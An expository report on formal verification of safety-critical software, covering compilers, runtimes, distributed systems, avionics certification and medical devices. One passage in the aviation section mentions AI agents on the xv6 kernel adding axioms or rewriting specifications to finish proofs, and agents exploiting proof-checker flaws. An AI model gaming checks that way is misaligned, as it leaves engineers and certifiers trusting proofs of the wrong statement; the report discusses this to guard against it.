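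CompCert's theorem gives no guarantee about a program with undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, because the C standard places no limits on what the program may do after such an error. Before relying on the theorem, engineers have to show that these errors cannot occur, which abstract interpretation can often do.

The theorem also covers only the middle stages of translating source text into machine code. *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* (Leroy, 2014) lists the stages that had no proof: reading the source text and working out its types at the start, and writing out the assembly code and turning it into an executable file at the end. A separate tool compares that file with CompCert's internal version of the assembly code, but nobody had proved that tool correct either. Leroy, who leads CompCert's development, also recommends testing the theorem's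 definitions of C and of the processor, because they are large and a proof cannot show that they match reality.

#### Random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much difference CompCert's proof makes. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a number computed from their variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. This works only if each program has one correct answer, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of choice that the C standard leaves open.

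"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the leading open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Six bugs that produced incorrect programs were found in the part of the CompCert compiler that reads the source code, which was not proved correct. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. The compiled program returned false, apparently because CompCert treated −1 as a very large positive number. Two more problems came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert could generate instructions that do not exist. The assembler,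 which runs after CompCert, rejected them. There were also a few crashes.

CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of the part that reads the source. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors. Csmith found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the evidence is limited. Even so, the absence of bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages is hard to explain unless the proof prevented them.

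#### Proving the machine code

Engineers can also remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving that the instructions it produced are correct, as the xv6 and OSS-Fuzz projects did. For the tank, they would have to show that the instructions leave the order "close" in the output register exactly when r ≥ 1,919, for every reading r. The faulty comparison would make this proof fail at r = 1,919, whichever compiler introduced it.

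Proving machine code directly requires a more detailed model of the processor than a proof about source code does, and engineers have to repair the proof after each compilation. The work of proving a compiler, by contrast, benefits every program compiled with it. Proving machine code makes more sense when the team must use a particular compiler, or when AI agents can repair the proofs.

### The runtime library

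Most programs also rely on a runtime library to reserve memory and read files. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code had a proof and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on compression software. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

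They did find a memory bug in the Lean runtime underneath. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in (lo + hi) / 2. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it if the file listed its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

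A file whose header listed a size of a few billion gigabytes could also crash lean-zip by making it run out of memory. No theorems had been proved about the code that reads the archive's headers, and it passed on the listed size without comparing it with the file's actual size.

The proof probably explains only part of the clean result. The compression theorem covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send anything. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without proofs, so an unproved Lean program might have survived the same fuzzing. The theorem rules out the program running without crashing but returning the wrong data, which the fuzzing did not mainly test for.

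A fault in the runtime can also undermine the proof checker, because Lean's kernel runs on it. Lean's August release fixed a counter in the runtime that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could have used the resulting memory corruption to make the kernel accept a contradiction. Checkers that did not use the Lean runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

### The operating system and the network

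A program that runs on several computers needs the operating system to send messages and save data, so its proof must include assumptions about how these services behave. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) checked such assumptions in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof.

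The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications. They also tested the systems with a tool that reordered and duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network, 3 in verification tools and 2 in specifications.

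| Assumption | What could happen instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a whole request | It returns part of the request | A Verdi server crashes |
| A client's text contains no line breaks | The client inserts one, followed by another command | Verdi carries out both commands |
| The old saved data survive until the new ones are safe | The server crashes after erasing the old data | Verdi loses data |
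| Each message arrives once | The network delivers it twice | Chapar replaces a new value with an old one |
| The program has enough memory for nested function calls | A server has missed more than 500,000 requests and asks for them | A Verdi server crashes |
| The prover has run | The prover has crashed | IronFleet's build tool reports that any program is correct |

The crash after 500,000 requests happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. It happened because the proof did not account for the memory that nested calls use. In IronFleet, the developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build script read the line reporting no errors and stopped before the line reporting the crash. The prover's logical core was not at fault.

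Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems are far larger and have many more users.

The connecting layer was usually only a few hundred lines long, short enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The researchers' test tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no bugs in this layer. But the study focused on the three systems and excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so it is weak evidence that those layers are safe to trust.

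### When the proved protocol and the running program differ

A proof may also describe something slightly different from the program customers run. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that lets a customer check which AI model wrote a reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then sends a cryptographic proof with each reply, which the customer's computer checks against the fingerprint. Each of these proofs is about 19 MB and covers one reply, whereas a formal proof covers every case.

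FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol for making and checking these files: an honest provider's file passes, a false claim has almost no chance of passing, and the file does not reveal the weights. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code) and that the developers do not promise that all three agree.

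Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they mean the same thing as the paper. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalise thirty pages of new cryptography, and likewise does not regard the result as a substitute for expert review.

How well the proof covers the running code depends on which program the customer uses. A slow checking program written in Lean accepts only claims that the theorem covers. Customers would normally use a fast C++ program, which takes about 17 seconds. It has no formal guarantee, though it gave the same answer as the Lean program in every test, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). This agreement is good evidence about ordinary files, but weaker evidence about a file forged to exploit a difference between the two programs.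 A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow program as well.

The program that produces the files has no formal proof either. A bug in it could not make a correct checking program accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights, because their secrecy depends on that program following the protocol.

FlashProve also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while AI services normally use floating point. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number version, and no reply matched that version's top choice of word or word fragment at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to pass the strict check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, points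 out that even then the check accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

### Hardware faults, wear and operators' mistakes

The processor, the sensor and the valve are the lowest layer that must still be trusted. Chip makers can prove that a circuit's design is correct, and engineers can compare a processor model with a real chip, as the xv6 researchers did. Neither method shows that a particular chip will still work after years of heat, radiation and vibration.

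A single memory fault can make a proven controller fail. In binary, the cut-off of 1,919 is 11101111111. If radiation flips the only 0 to a 1, the cut-off becomes 2,047. The sensor reads at most 2,015 mm when the water reaches the rim, so the controller would let the tank overflow. Memory with error correction can repair one flipped bit. Engineers can also include such faults in the model and prove that the controller tolerates any one of them, but then they have to assume that two never happen together.

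As equipment wears, assumptions that were true when the engineers wrote them down can become false. Dirt can make a sensor less accurate than the 15 mm assumed in the proof, and only inspection and maintenance will reveal it.

Operators can also defeat a correct controller. Somebody may switch the valve to manual control to clean a filter and forget to switch it back, or enter the wrong tank's depth. Engineers could make the software refuse any cut-off above 1,919 mm and prove that it always does, but they could not prove that nobody will ever need to override the limit in an emergency, or that anyone who does will be right.

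Plants need protection that doesn't depend on the verified software or its sensor. A float switch near the tank's rim could close a spring-loaded inlet valve by cutting its power. This would stop the water after a flipped bit, a dirty sensor or a forgotten manual setting, but if the valve itself had stuck open, the plant would need a second valve.

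## Aircraft: obtaining certification credit for proof

Aviation has rules for most of these layers. A company that wants to fly new software must show a certification authority how it checked the requirements, the code, the compiled instructions and its own tools. Since the end of 2011, the rules have explicitly allowed proof to replace some of the tests. Airbus was already doing this by special agreement, but other companies have been slow to follow.

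### From a requirement to machine code

DO-178C, the current version of the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, use the standard as their main basis for approving commercial aircraft software. The standard sets objectives for each level, and suppliers largely choose their own methods for meeting them.

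For example, a supplier would develop software in stages for ground spoilers, the wing panels that help press an aircraft onto the runway after landing.

| Stage | For the spoilers |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers help the aircraft to stop, and never extend in flight |
| High-level requirement | The software extends the spoilers when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed them, and at no other time |
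| Low-level requirement | A function takes two true/false inputs, `ground` and `armed`, and returns true exactly when both are true |
| Source code | `extend := ground and armed` |
| Executable object code | The machine instructions that the compiler produces from that line |

At each stage, engineers must show that the result complies with the previous stage. They must also be able to trace every requirement to code, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Then they test the machine code against both the high-level and low-level requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs. Tests with abnormal inputs check what the standard calls robustness.

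This takes a lot of work even for tiny functions. Leroy lists 15 unit tests for a one-line function that returns the larger of two numbers, including cases with infinity and with values that are not numbers. Moy and Ledinot report that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development.

Engineers also have to measure structural coverage, which shows how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The required coverage gets stricter with the level.

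| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage | Fewest tests that cover the spoiler line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changes the outcome by itself | Both inputs true; only `ground` true; only `armed` true |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision comes out both true and false | Both inputs true; both false |
| C | Major | Each statement runs | Any one test |
| D | Minor | None | None |
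| E | No effect | None | None |

Suppose the programmer wrote `or` instead of `and`. The two tests listed for level B would pass, but the spoilers would extend in flight as soon as the pilot armed them. The tests listed for level A would expose the mistake. A careful engineer would test the dangerous case at any level, because the requirement mentions it, but at level B the coverage figure would not show that this test was missing.

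### Four activities that replace code coverage

A proof does not run the code, so it produces no coverage to measure. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, therefore sets four other activities for engineers who replace tests with proof.

Engineers must cover every requirement with evidence. Where that evidence is a proof, they must also identify and justify each of its assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

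They must also show that the set of requirements is complete. Suppose the low-level requirements for the spoilers had only two rules: extend if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed them, and do not extend if the aircraft is in the air. Neither rule covers an aircraft on the ground with unarmed spoilers. The kind of check engineers ran on Darlington's tables would find this gap, but it would not find a requirement that nobody thought of, such as what the spoilers should do if the aircraft bounces.

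Data-flow analysis shows that each output depends only on the inputs the design lists for it. If the spoiler function also used flap position, the analysis would report a dependency that is not in the design.

Finally, engineers must look for extraneous code, which is code that no requirement calls for. Proof does little to help find code that can never run, because any theorem about what happens when a line runs is trivially true if the line never runs. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical tool for finding such code would miss some of it, and DO-178C does not accept a formal analysis that can miss cases. DO-333 therefore requires a review or another non-formal analysis.

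With these activities in place, proof can replace nearly all tests of the machine code. According to AdaCore, the exceptions are the tests that show the software works on its actual computer. Other formal tools check non-functional properties. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* lists stack overflows, missed deadlines and runtime errors among the faults that abstract interpretation can address.

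Suppliers were slow to use the supplement. Moy wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that no certification project had acknowledged using it in its first five years, largely because there was no general agreement on how to apply it. AdaCore still describes experience with using proof in place of tests as somewhat limited.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal tools from research projects to its software teams in 2001. On parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport, it replaced some unit tests with unit proof, which is done one C function at a time. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, had no provision for this, so Airbus worked with the authorities to have unit proof accepted as an alternative way to comply.

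*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer version of the process, with a real function as an example. The function reports on a hardware unit that copies data without occupying the processor. It reads a status register, in which one bit shows that the unit is busy and another that an error has occurred.

An engineer first writes the low-level requirements as a formal contract:

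| Busy bit | Error bit | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Busy |
| 0 | 1 | Error |
| 0 | 0 | OK |

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, because the hardware may change the register's value between readings.

A programmer then writes the function in C. The design numbers the register's bits from 0 to 31 starting at the left, as the hardware's data sheet does. The busy bit is number 29, so the code has to test it with the mask 2², or 4. If the programmer counted from the right and used 2²⁹, the proof would fail.

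A tool then works out how data and control flow through the code and checks that the flow matches the design. Next, it tries to prove that the function meets its contract. It proved the status function without help. For a function with a loop, an engineer has to supply the invariant and may also have to guide the solver through steps it cannot prove alone.

The proof is about the C source code, so the last step is to confirm that the proved properties still hold for the compiled machine code. Airbus's engineers do this by analysing what the compiler and its settings do to the source. They still run integration tests because the high-level requirements are written in ordinary language and some involve timing and hardware.

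Other tools justify some of the proof's assumptions. For example, the proof tool can assume that arithmetic never overflows, which makes more of the proofs automatic. Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, then has to verify this assumption. Another tool shows that rounding errors are small enough for the proof to treat floating-point numbers as exact.

Engineers can prove some functions and test others. A project file records which method they used for each function, and they can switch methods without changing the requirements. They test assembly code and unusual C code rather than proving it.

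Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figures. Brahmi and colleagues give some for the newer process. Verification had reached about 70 percent of Airbus's software development costs, and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. On the first two projects, engineers could use proof for about 90 percent of the code, and about 90 percent of the proofs were automatic once the loop invariants were in place. Brahmi and colleagues, who worked on the process, had no definite measurements yet but expected to save 50 percent, much of it from generating documents, code templates and test programs automatically.

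### Robustness analysis at Dassault

Dassault-Aviation has used proof for a different purpose, on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers draw the control laws as diagrams, and a tool generates C code from them. Each unit they analyse has about 50,000 lines, far more than the single functions in Airbus's unit proofs.

The diagrams contain a few hundred assertions that must hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Most limit the values the software passes to library functions. For example, an assertion might require that the input to a square-root function is never negative. Whether that is true can depend on calculations throughout the unit, so the analysis has to follow ranges of values through all the code. Abstract interpretation is well suited to this. It proved the 85 percent of assertions mentioned earlier and checked for runtime errors such as overflow.

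Dassault had previously justified these assertions by hand, because testing what happens when an internal assertion fails was expensive and inconclusive. The proofs strengthened this human analysis rather than replacing existing tests, which Moy and Ledinot acknowledge rules out a simple comparison of costs. The work was experimental, so it is weaker evidence than Airbus's about what an authority will accept, but it does show that largely automatic proof is feasible for flight software of this size.

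### Qualifying the tools

If engineers skip a check because a tool has done it, they need evidence that the tool is reliable. The companion standard DO-330 requires tool qualification when a tool automates, reduces or eliminates a process and nobody verifies the tool's output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on what an error in the tool could do. TQL-1 is the most demanding level.

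| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when engineers also use the tool's result to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The table sets less demanding requirements for proof tools because they can miss a fault but do not produce the flight software. A compiler produces that software, so at level A it would need TQL-1 unless engineers checked its output some other way.

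Qualification applies to one project and one specific use. A vendor can call its tool "qualifiable", but the next customer has to qualify it again, although an earlier success makes this easier. The evidence is also specific to particular settings, processors, operating systems and libraries. Brahmi and colleagues describe a combinatorial explosion of such contexts in Airbus's older processes. Their newer system detects when a tool lacks qualification for a context and runs the necessary tests automatically.

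### The compiler for the ATR 42 and 72

Qualifying a compiler takes so much work that suppliers seldom do it. They usually test the machine code instead, and at level A they also analyse how it corresponds to the source. To make that analysis easier, they may choose compiler settings that keep the structure of the source code, but these settings can make the software slower.

CompCert, the proved C compiler, offered a way to avoid some of this work, but it took a long time to reach a certified aircraft. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) describes how Airbus and the French research institute Inria evaluated it for level A flight control software. In 2014, Leroy still called the qualification of a C compiler a "very hypothetical" question, because nobody had tried it and it might not be worthwhile. Industry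 feedback also suggested that people would probably have to review CompCert's own code, since a tool had generated it from the definitions used in the proof.

AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that the CompCert compiler had been officially qualified at the beginning of the year. The computer is for the ATR 42 and 72, which are regional turboprop airliners. AbsInt sells CompCert, so it has a commercial interest in the announcement. The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

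The saving comes from joining two proofs. Let R be the set of behaviours that the low-level requirements allow. Unit proof shows that every behaviour of the source program, B(S), is in R. Adding CompCert's theorem about the compiled program, B(C), gives

B(C) ⊆ B(S) ⊆ R.

The machine code therefore meets the low-level requirements too, so the supplier can drop some of the tests that would otherwise show this, including some robustness tests. It can also let the compiler optimise the code. The supplier still has to test the code against the high-level requirements and on the actual computer, and to unit-test any function that engineers have not proved. AbsInt does not say how many tests the ATR project dropped or how much money it saved.

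According to AbsInt, this was the first time that anyone could claim certification credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler on critical aircraft software. *CompCert* (Kästner, Wünsche and colleagues, 2018) had already described the CompCert compiler's use for credit under the nuclear software standard, IEC 60880.

A supplier without a qualified compiler has a cheaper but weaker option. Moy proposes compiling the contracts into the program as checks and running the integration tests with them switched on. If the compiler had mistranslated the code, a proved contract would very probably fail. Engineers then rerun the tests without the checks and compare the outputs, to make sure that the checks did not change how the compiler treated the code. This gives evidence only about the inputs tested, whereas CompCert's theorem covers all inputs.

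### What an AI-written proof would need

In Airbus's process, an AI model could write the loop invariants and guide the solver, as engineers do now. The model should not need qualification, because DO-330 applies to tools whose output nobody verifies, and the proof tool verifies every step the model generates. This matters because qualifying a large language model would be very hard, and a supplier might have to start again with each new version.

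The proof tool needs qualification, but probably only at TQL-4 or TQL-5, even for level A software, because it can miss a fault but cannot introduce one. If the proof was written in a proof assistant, the checker would be the tool that needs qualification.

The tool that translates the C function and its contract into the statement that the checker examines also needs qualification, or its output needs an independent check. If that tool dropped the rule about the error bit, the checker would correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

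The model might also add an axiom or rewrite a specification to finish its proof, as some of the agents that worked on the xv6 kernel did. DO-333 already requires engineers to justify every assumption, but they should also prevent the model from editing the contracts and use a tool to list every assumption and axiom in the finished proof.

The usual evidence for qualifying a proof checker may also be inadequate when AI models write the proofs. Supplier tests can show that a checker works for normal proofs, but not that it would withstand an agent exploiting flaws like those in Lean's kernel. Leroy reported in 2014, long before this was a concern, that several independent checkers would be "a big plus" for qualification.

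#### Who reviews the specification

An engineer who did not write the low-level requirements should compare them with the high-level ones. Leroy notes that aviation separates development from verification, preferably assigning them to different teams, whereas mathematicians like to define something and immediately prove facts about it. An AI agent that wrote the requirement, the code and the proof would remove this separation. If it misunderstood when the spoilers should extend, the same error would appear in all three, so the proof would not expose it. A second copy of the same model might make the same mistake, so it would be a poor substitute for a person.

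Somebody must also check the high-level requirements. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues developed rule-based software to keep drones away from other aircraft, as a level B case study (*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, 2025). When they modelled their requirements formally, a tool found a scenario in which the drone detected a threat but did nothing. One requirement did not specify when to begin a manoeuvre, and another did not specify which threat to deal with first.

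Zrelli and colleagues corrected the requirements, and the tool then found no counterexample. It had searched only scenarios with up to five of each kind of object, so the result was not a proof for every situation. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then checked them against the standard's objectives. Faults in the system requirements went back to the system engineers, because a software team cannot decide alone what an aircraft should do.

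If AI writes the source code too, reviewers also have to look for extraneous code, which a proof may not detect. They do not need to read the proof, but the code must be short and clear enough for them to trace to its requirements.

Companies already sell tools for this. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) promotes a product that combines AI-written code with proof in SPARK and traces the code to requirements. AdaCore advertises that the product "proves every line". Even if it does, engineers still have to review the contracts and test the software on the aircraft's computer.

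### What the authorities have said

Aviation authorities have published a good deal about AI since 2025, but mostly about AI used in aviation operations rather than AI that helps develop ordinary software.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) describes them as technical guidance on trustworthiness, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists or cooperates with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

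In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest guidance for comment. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The FAA published its own plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in 2024. The Air Current describes it as an incremental approach that treats AI as a tool rather than a human. A March 2025 FAA notice, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services*, applies to the agency's employees and contractors and does not cover what manufacturers may submit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both authorities are working out how to adapt existing safety standards to AI.

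An AI-written proof fits awkwardly into these plans, because no AI runs on the aircraft. The finished product is ordinary code with a proof, which DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 already cover. A supplier would probably do best to use those standards and describe the AI's part in its certification plan. AdaCore advises suppliers to give the authorities such a plan early, with a justification of the formal method and the theory behind it. The authorities could still ask for more, since the standards date from 2011 and were not written with AI-written proofs in mind.

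### Next steps, from easiest to hardest

| Step | What it could save | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes loop invariants and guides the solver in an existing unit-proof process | Engineers' time on proofs that are not automatic | Stopping the AI from changing contracts or adding assumptions |
| A second aircraft project uses CompCert | Tests and analysis of machine code | The project has to qualify the compiler again for its own use |
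| AI proves functions that are too hard for automatic solvers, using a proof assistant | More unit tests | The supplier must qualify both the checker and the translation from C, with little precedent |
| AI drafts the low-level requirements and the code | Much of the design and programming work | Finding independent reviewers who understand both the aircraft and formal contracts |
| Engineers formalise high-level requirements and prove them | Some integration tests | The requirements involve timing, hardware and many functions at once |

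A company that already uses unit proof could try the first step now, since that step changes who writes the hints and leaves the certified process almost unchanged. The saving would be limited, because about 90 percent of Airbus's proofs were already automatic. A company that still relies on unit tests has more to gain, but it would first have to write formal low-level requirements, probably for a new or redesigned computer, as with the ATR, rather than one that already has approval.

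The last step is much harder because a requirement such as "Extend the spoilers within half a second of landing" depends on the landing-gear sensors, the data network, the order in which the computer runs its programs and the speed of the hydraulics. A proof would need a model of each, and engineers would have to test those models on real equipment. Even then, DO-333 would require tests of the finished software on the computer that will run it.

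## Medical devices: from research models to approved products

Medical devices also contain software that can kill when it fails, but formal proof has rarely been applied to the devices that patients use. Over the past two decades, researchers have proved properties of infusion pumps, pacemakers, a radiotherapy machine and an insulin-dosing app. Only the proofs for the last two concern software that has been used to treat anyone. The radiotherapy machine runs at one hospital, one person uses the app, and no manufacturer sells either.

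### The generic infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug or fluid into a patient at a set rate. *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011) states that between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and firms carried out 87 recalls. The FDA had long judged pump software mainly by how the manufacturer developed it, which gives only indirect evidence of its quality. Its engineers therefore joined university researchers in the Generic Infusion Pump project, which published a hazard analysis, safety requirements and a model for manufacturers to adapt.

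In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) worked on the pain-relief version of the pump, which lets the patient press a button for an extra dose, or bolus. They translated the FDA's model by hand into state machines with clocks and more than 50 states in total, then tried to check the translated model against the project's 97 requirements.

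| Outcome | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the model | 20 | No bolus during the self-test at power-on |
| Formalisable, but the model lacked the detail | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug before every bolus |
| Not formalisable, but testable on the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow should be "minimal" |

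The model met all 20, but only after the researchers added missing time limits to it. Some of the 20 were also weaker than the original requirements. The pump must raise an alarm when the calculated volume of drug falls to a set level, but the model left out the component that does the calculation, so Kim and colleagues proved only that the alarm follows once that component reports a low volume. The pump must also refuse a bolus during any alarm, but the formula they print for this rule covers only the alarm for an unknown drug.

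A tool then generated C code from the model. The researchers hand-wrote the code connecting it to the motor and buttons, ran the result on hardware from a used pump, and tested it against the model. It remained a prototype. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* page offers the material for academic research only and leaves manufacturers responsible for verifying their own products.

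*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) adapts the generic model to the T34, a portable syringe pump common in palliative care. It says such work has spread slowly because some companies keep their designs secret and few implementations of the generic models exist.

### The pacemaker challenge

Boston Scientific published the specification of one of its older pacemakers as a challenge to formal-methods researchers. According to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, entrants could submit anything from formal requirements to complete software for a specified chip. One team that modelled all the pacemaker's functions found many omissions and ambiguities in the specification and had to consult the medical literature to resolve them. Another team also modelled the heart, because whether a pulse is safe depends on what the heart is doing.

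Wassyng's *The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems* concludes that the pacemaker challenge was not focused enough but was unexpectedly successful in teaching. The challenge was never likely to lead to a product, because the pacemaker was already a generation old.

### A radiotherapy machine in clinical use

The University of Washington Medical Center has treated cancer patients with a neutron beam since 1984. In 2015 its staff rewrote the control program in EPICS, a toolkit for scientific instruments that some of its experienced developers advise against using for safety-critical work. According to *Automatic Formal Verification for EPICS*, by Jacky, Banerian and colleagues, the staff compensated by using only a small part of EPICS, with no loops. Computer scientists at the university also built a tool that checks a property of such programs for every possible input.

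The main property was that the beam must be off whenever a machine setting differs from the prescription by more than a tolerance, unless the operator overrides the check. One setting is the angle of the gantry, which rotates around the patient. With a prescribed angle A, a measured angle B and a tolerance C, the program accepted the gantry's position if

|A − B| ≤ C or |A − (360 − B)| ≤ C.

The programmer had added the second test so that 0 and 360 degrees would count as the same angle. But it also accepts 270 degrees when the prescription is 90, because 360 − 270 = 90. The beam could therefore have entered the patient from the opposite side. A correct second test would be |A − B| ≥ 360 − C.

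The hospital's engineers noticed a fault during the first production run, before the tool found this error. They told the tool's builders only that the fault involved the gantry angle, and the tool then produced an example, although Jacky and colleagues credit the tool with finding the error after reviews and tests had missed it. The tool found a second problem without a hint. The control program relied on a quirk in an EPICS library, and after an upgrade, the beam could have turned on with some settings wrong.

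The tool works from a reconstruction of how EPICS behaves, so the staff still test the real program thoroughly. They also depend on relays and other hardware close to the beam, and some of the evidence for that hardware is expert review. The work shows that a small team can prove useful properties of a clinical system, but this team maintained its own machine and could choose a programming style that suited the tool.

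### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes can use a system that reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and nobody can remove it after delivery. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, built such a system as a phone app and kept the critical code small. Their core dose calculation is 25 lines long, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS, an existing open-source system.

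They rewrote critical parts of the app in Dafny, proved them there and copied the corrected code back into the app's own language by hand. They added tests because the proof would not catch a copying mistake. The work uncovered nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in code that seemed less critical, such as user settings, but affected the algorithms in subtle ways.

The proofs concern the patient's true glucose level, which the app cannot access directly. Venugopalan and colleagues represented it with a ghost variable, a quantity that exists only in the proof. As in the water-tank proof, they assumed that the sensor's error stays within a fixed limit, in this case the manufacturer's.

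The body's response to insulin is harder to bound. The app predicts how fast glucose should change and stops insulin if the level falls much faster than that. Over 90 days, one user's readings crossed this threshold 9 percent of the time, or about two hours a day. In the week the researchers examined closely, exercise explained every episode of 30 minutes or more. They would have learned little about those hours from a theorem that assumed the prediction was accurate.

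That user had dosed with the app since November 2023. Six others tried only its warnings of low glucose.

### What regulators ask for

The main standard for medical device software is IEC 62304. A manufacturer assigns its software to class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes need more evidence, and class C software needs a detailed design for every unit.

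According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the next edition will replace the current classes with two levels, the higher of which combines B and C. The standard would then no longer have a separate class for software that could kill, where proof is most likely to be worth the effort. Critical Software, an engineering company, reports that the final draft stage began in May 2026, with publication forecast for 2027 and formal adoption by regulators two to three years later.

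In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks for more documentation, including the plans and results of unit and integration tests, when a failure could cause death or serious injury. For infusion pumps, the agency also recommends an assurance case in its 2014 guidance. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence, and a formal proof could serve as part of that evidence.

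Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new submission. A company could use such a plan to retrain the model that suggests doses while leaving a formally verified dose limiter untouched. The limiter's proof would still apply if it didn't rely on any assumptions about the model.

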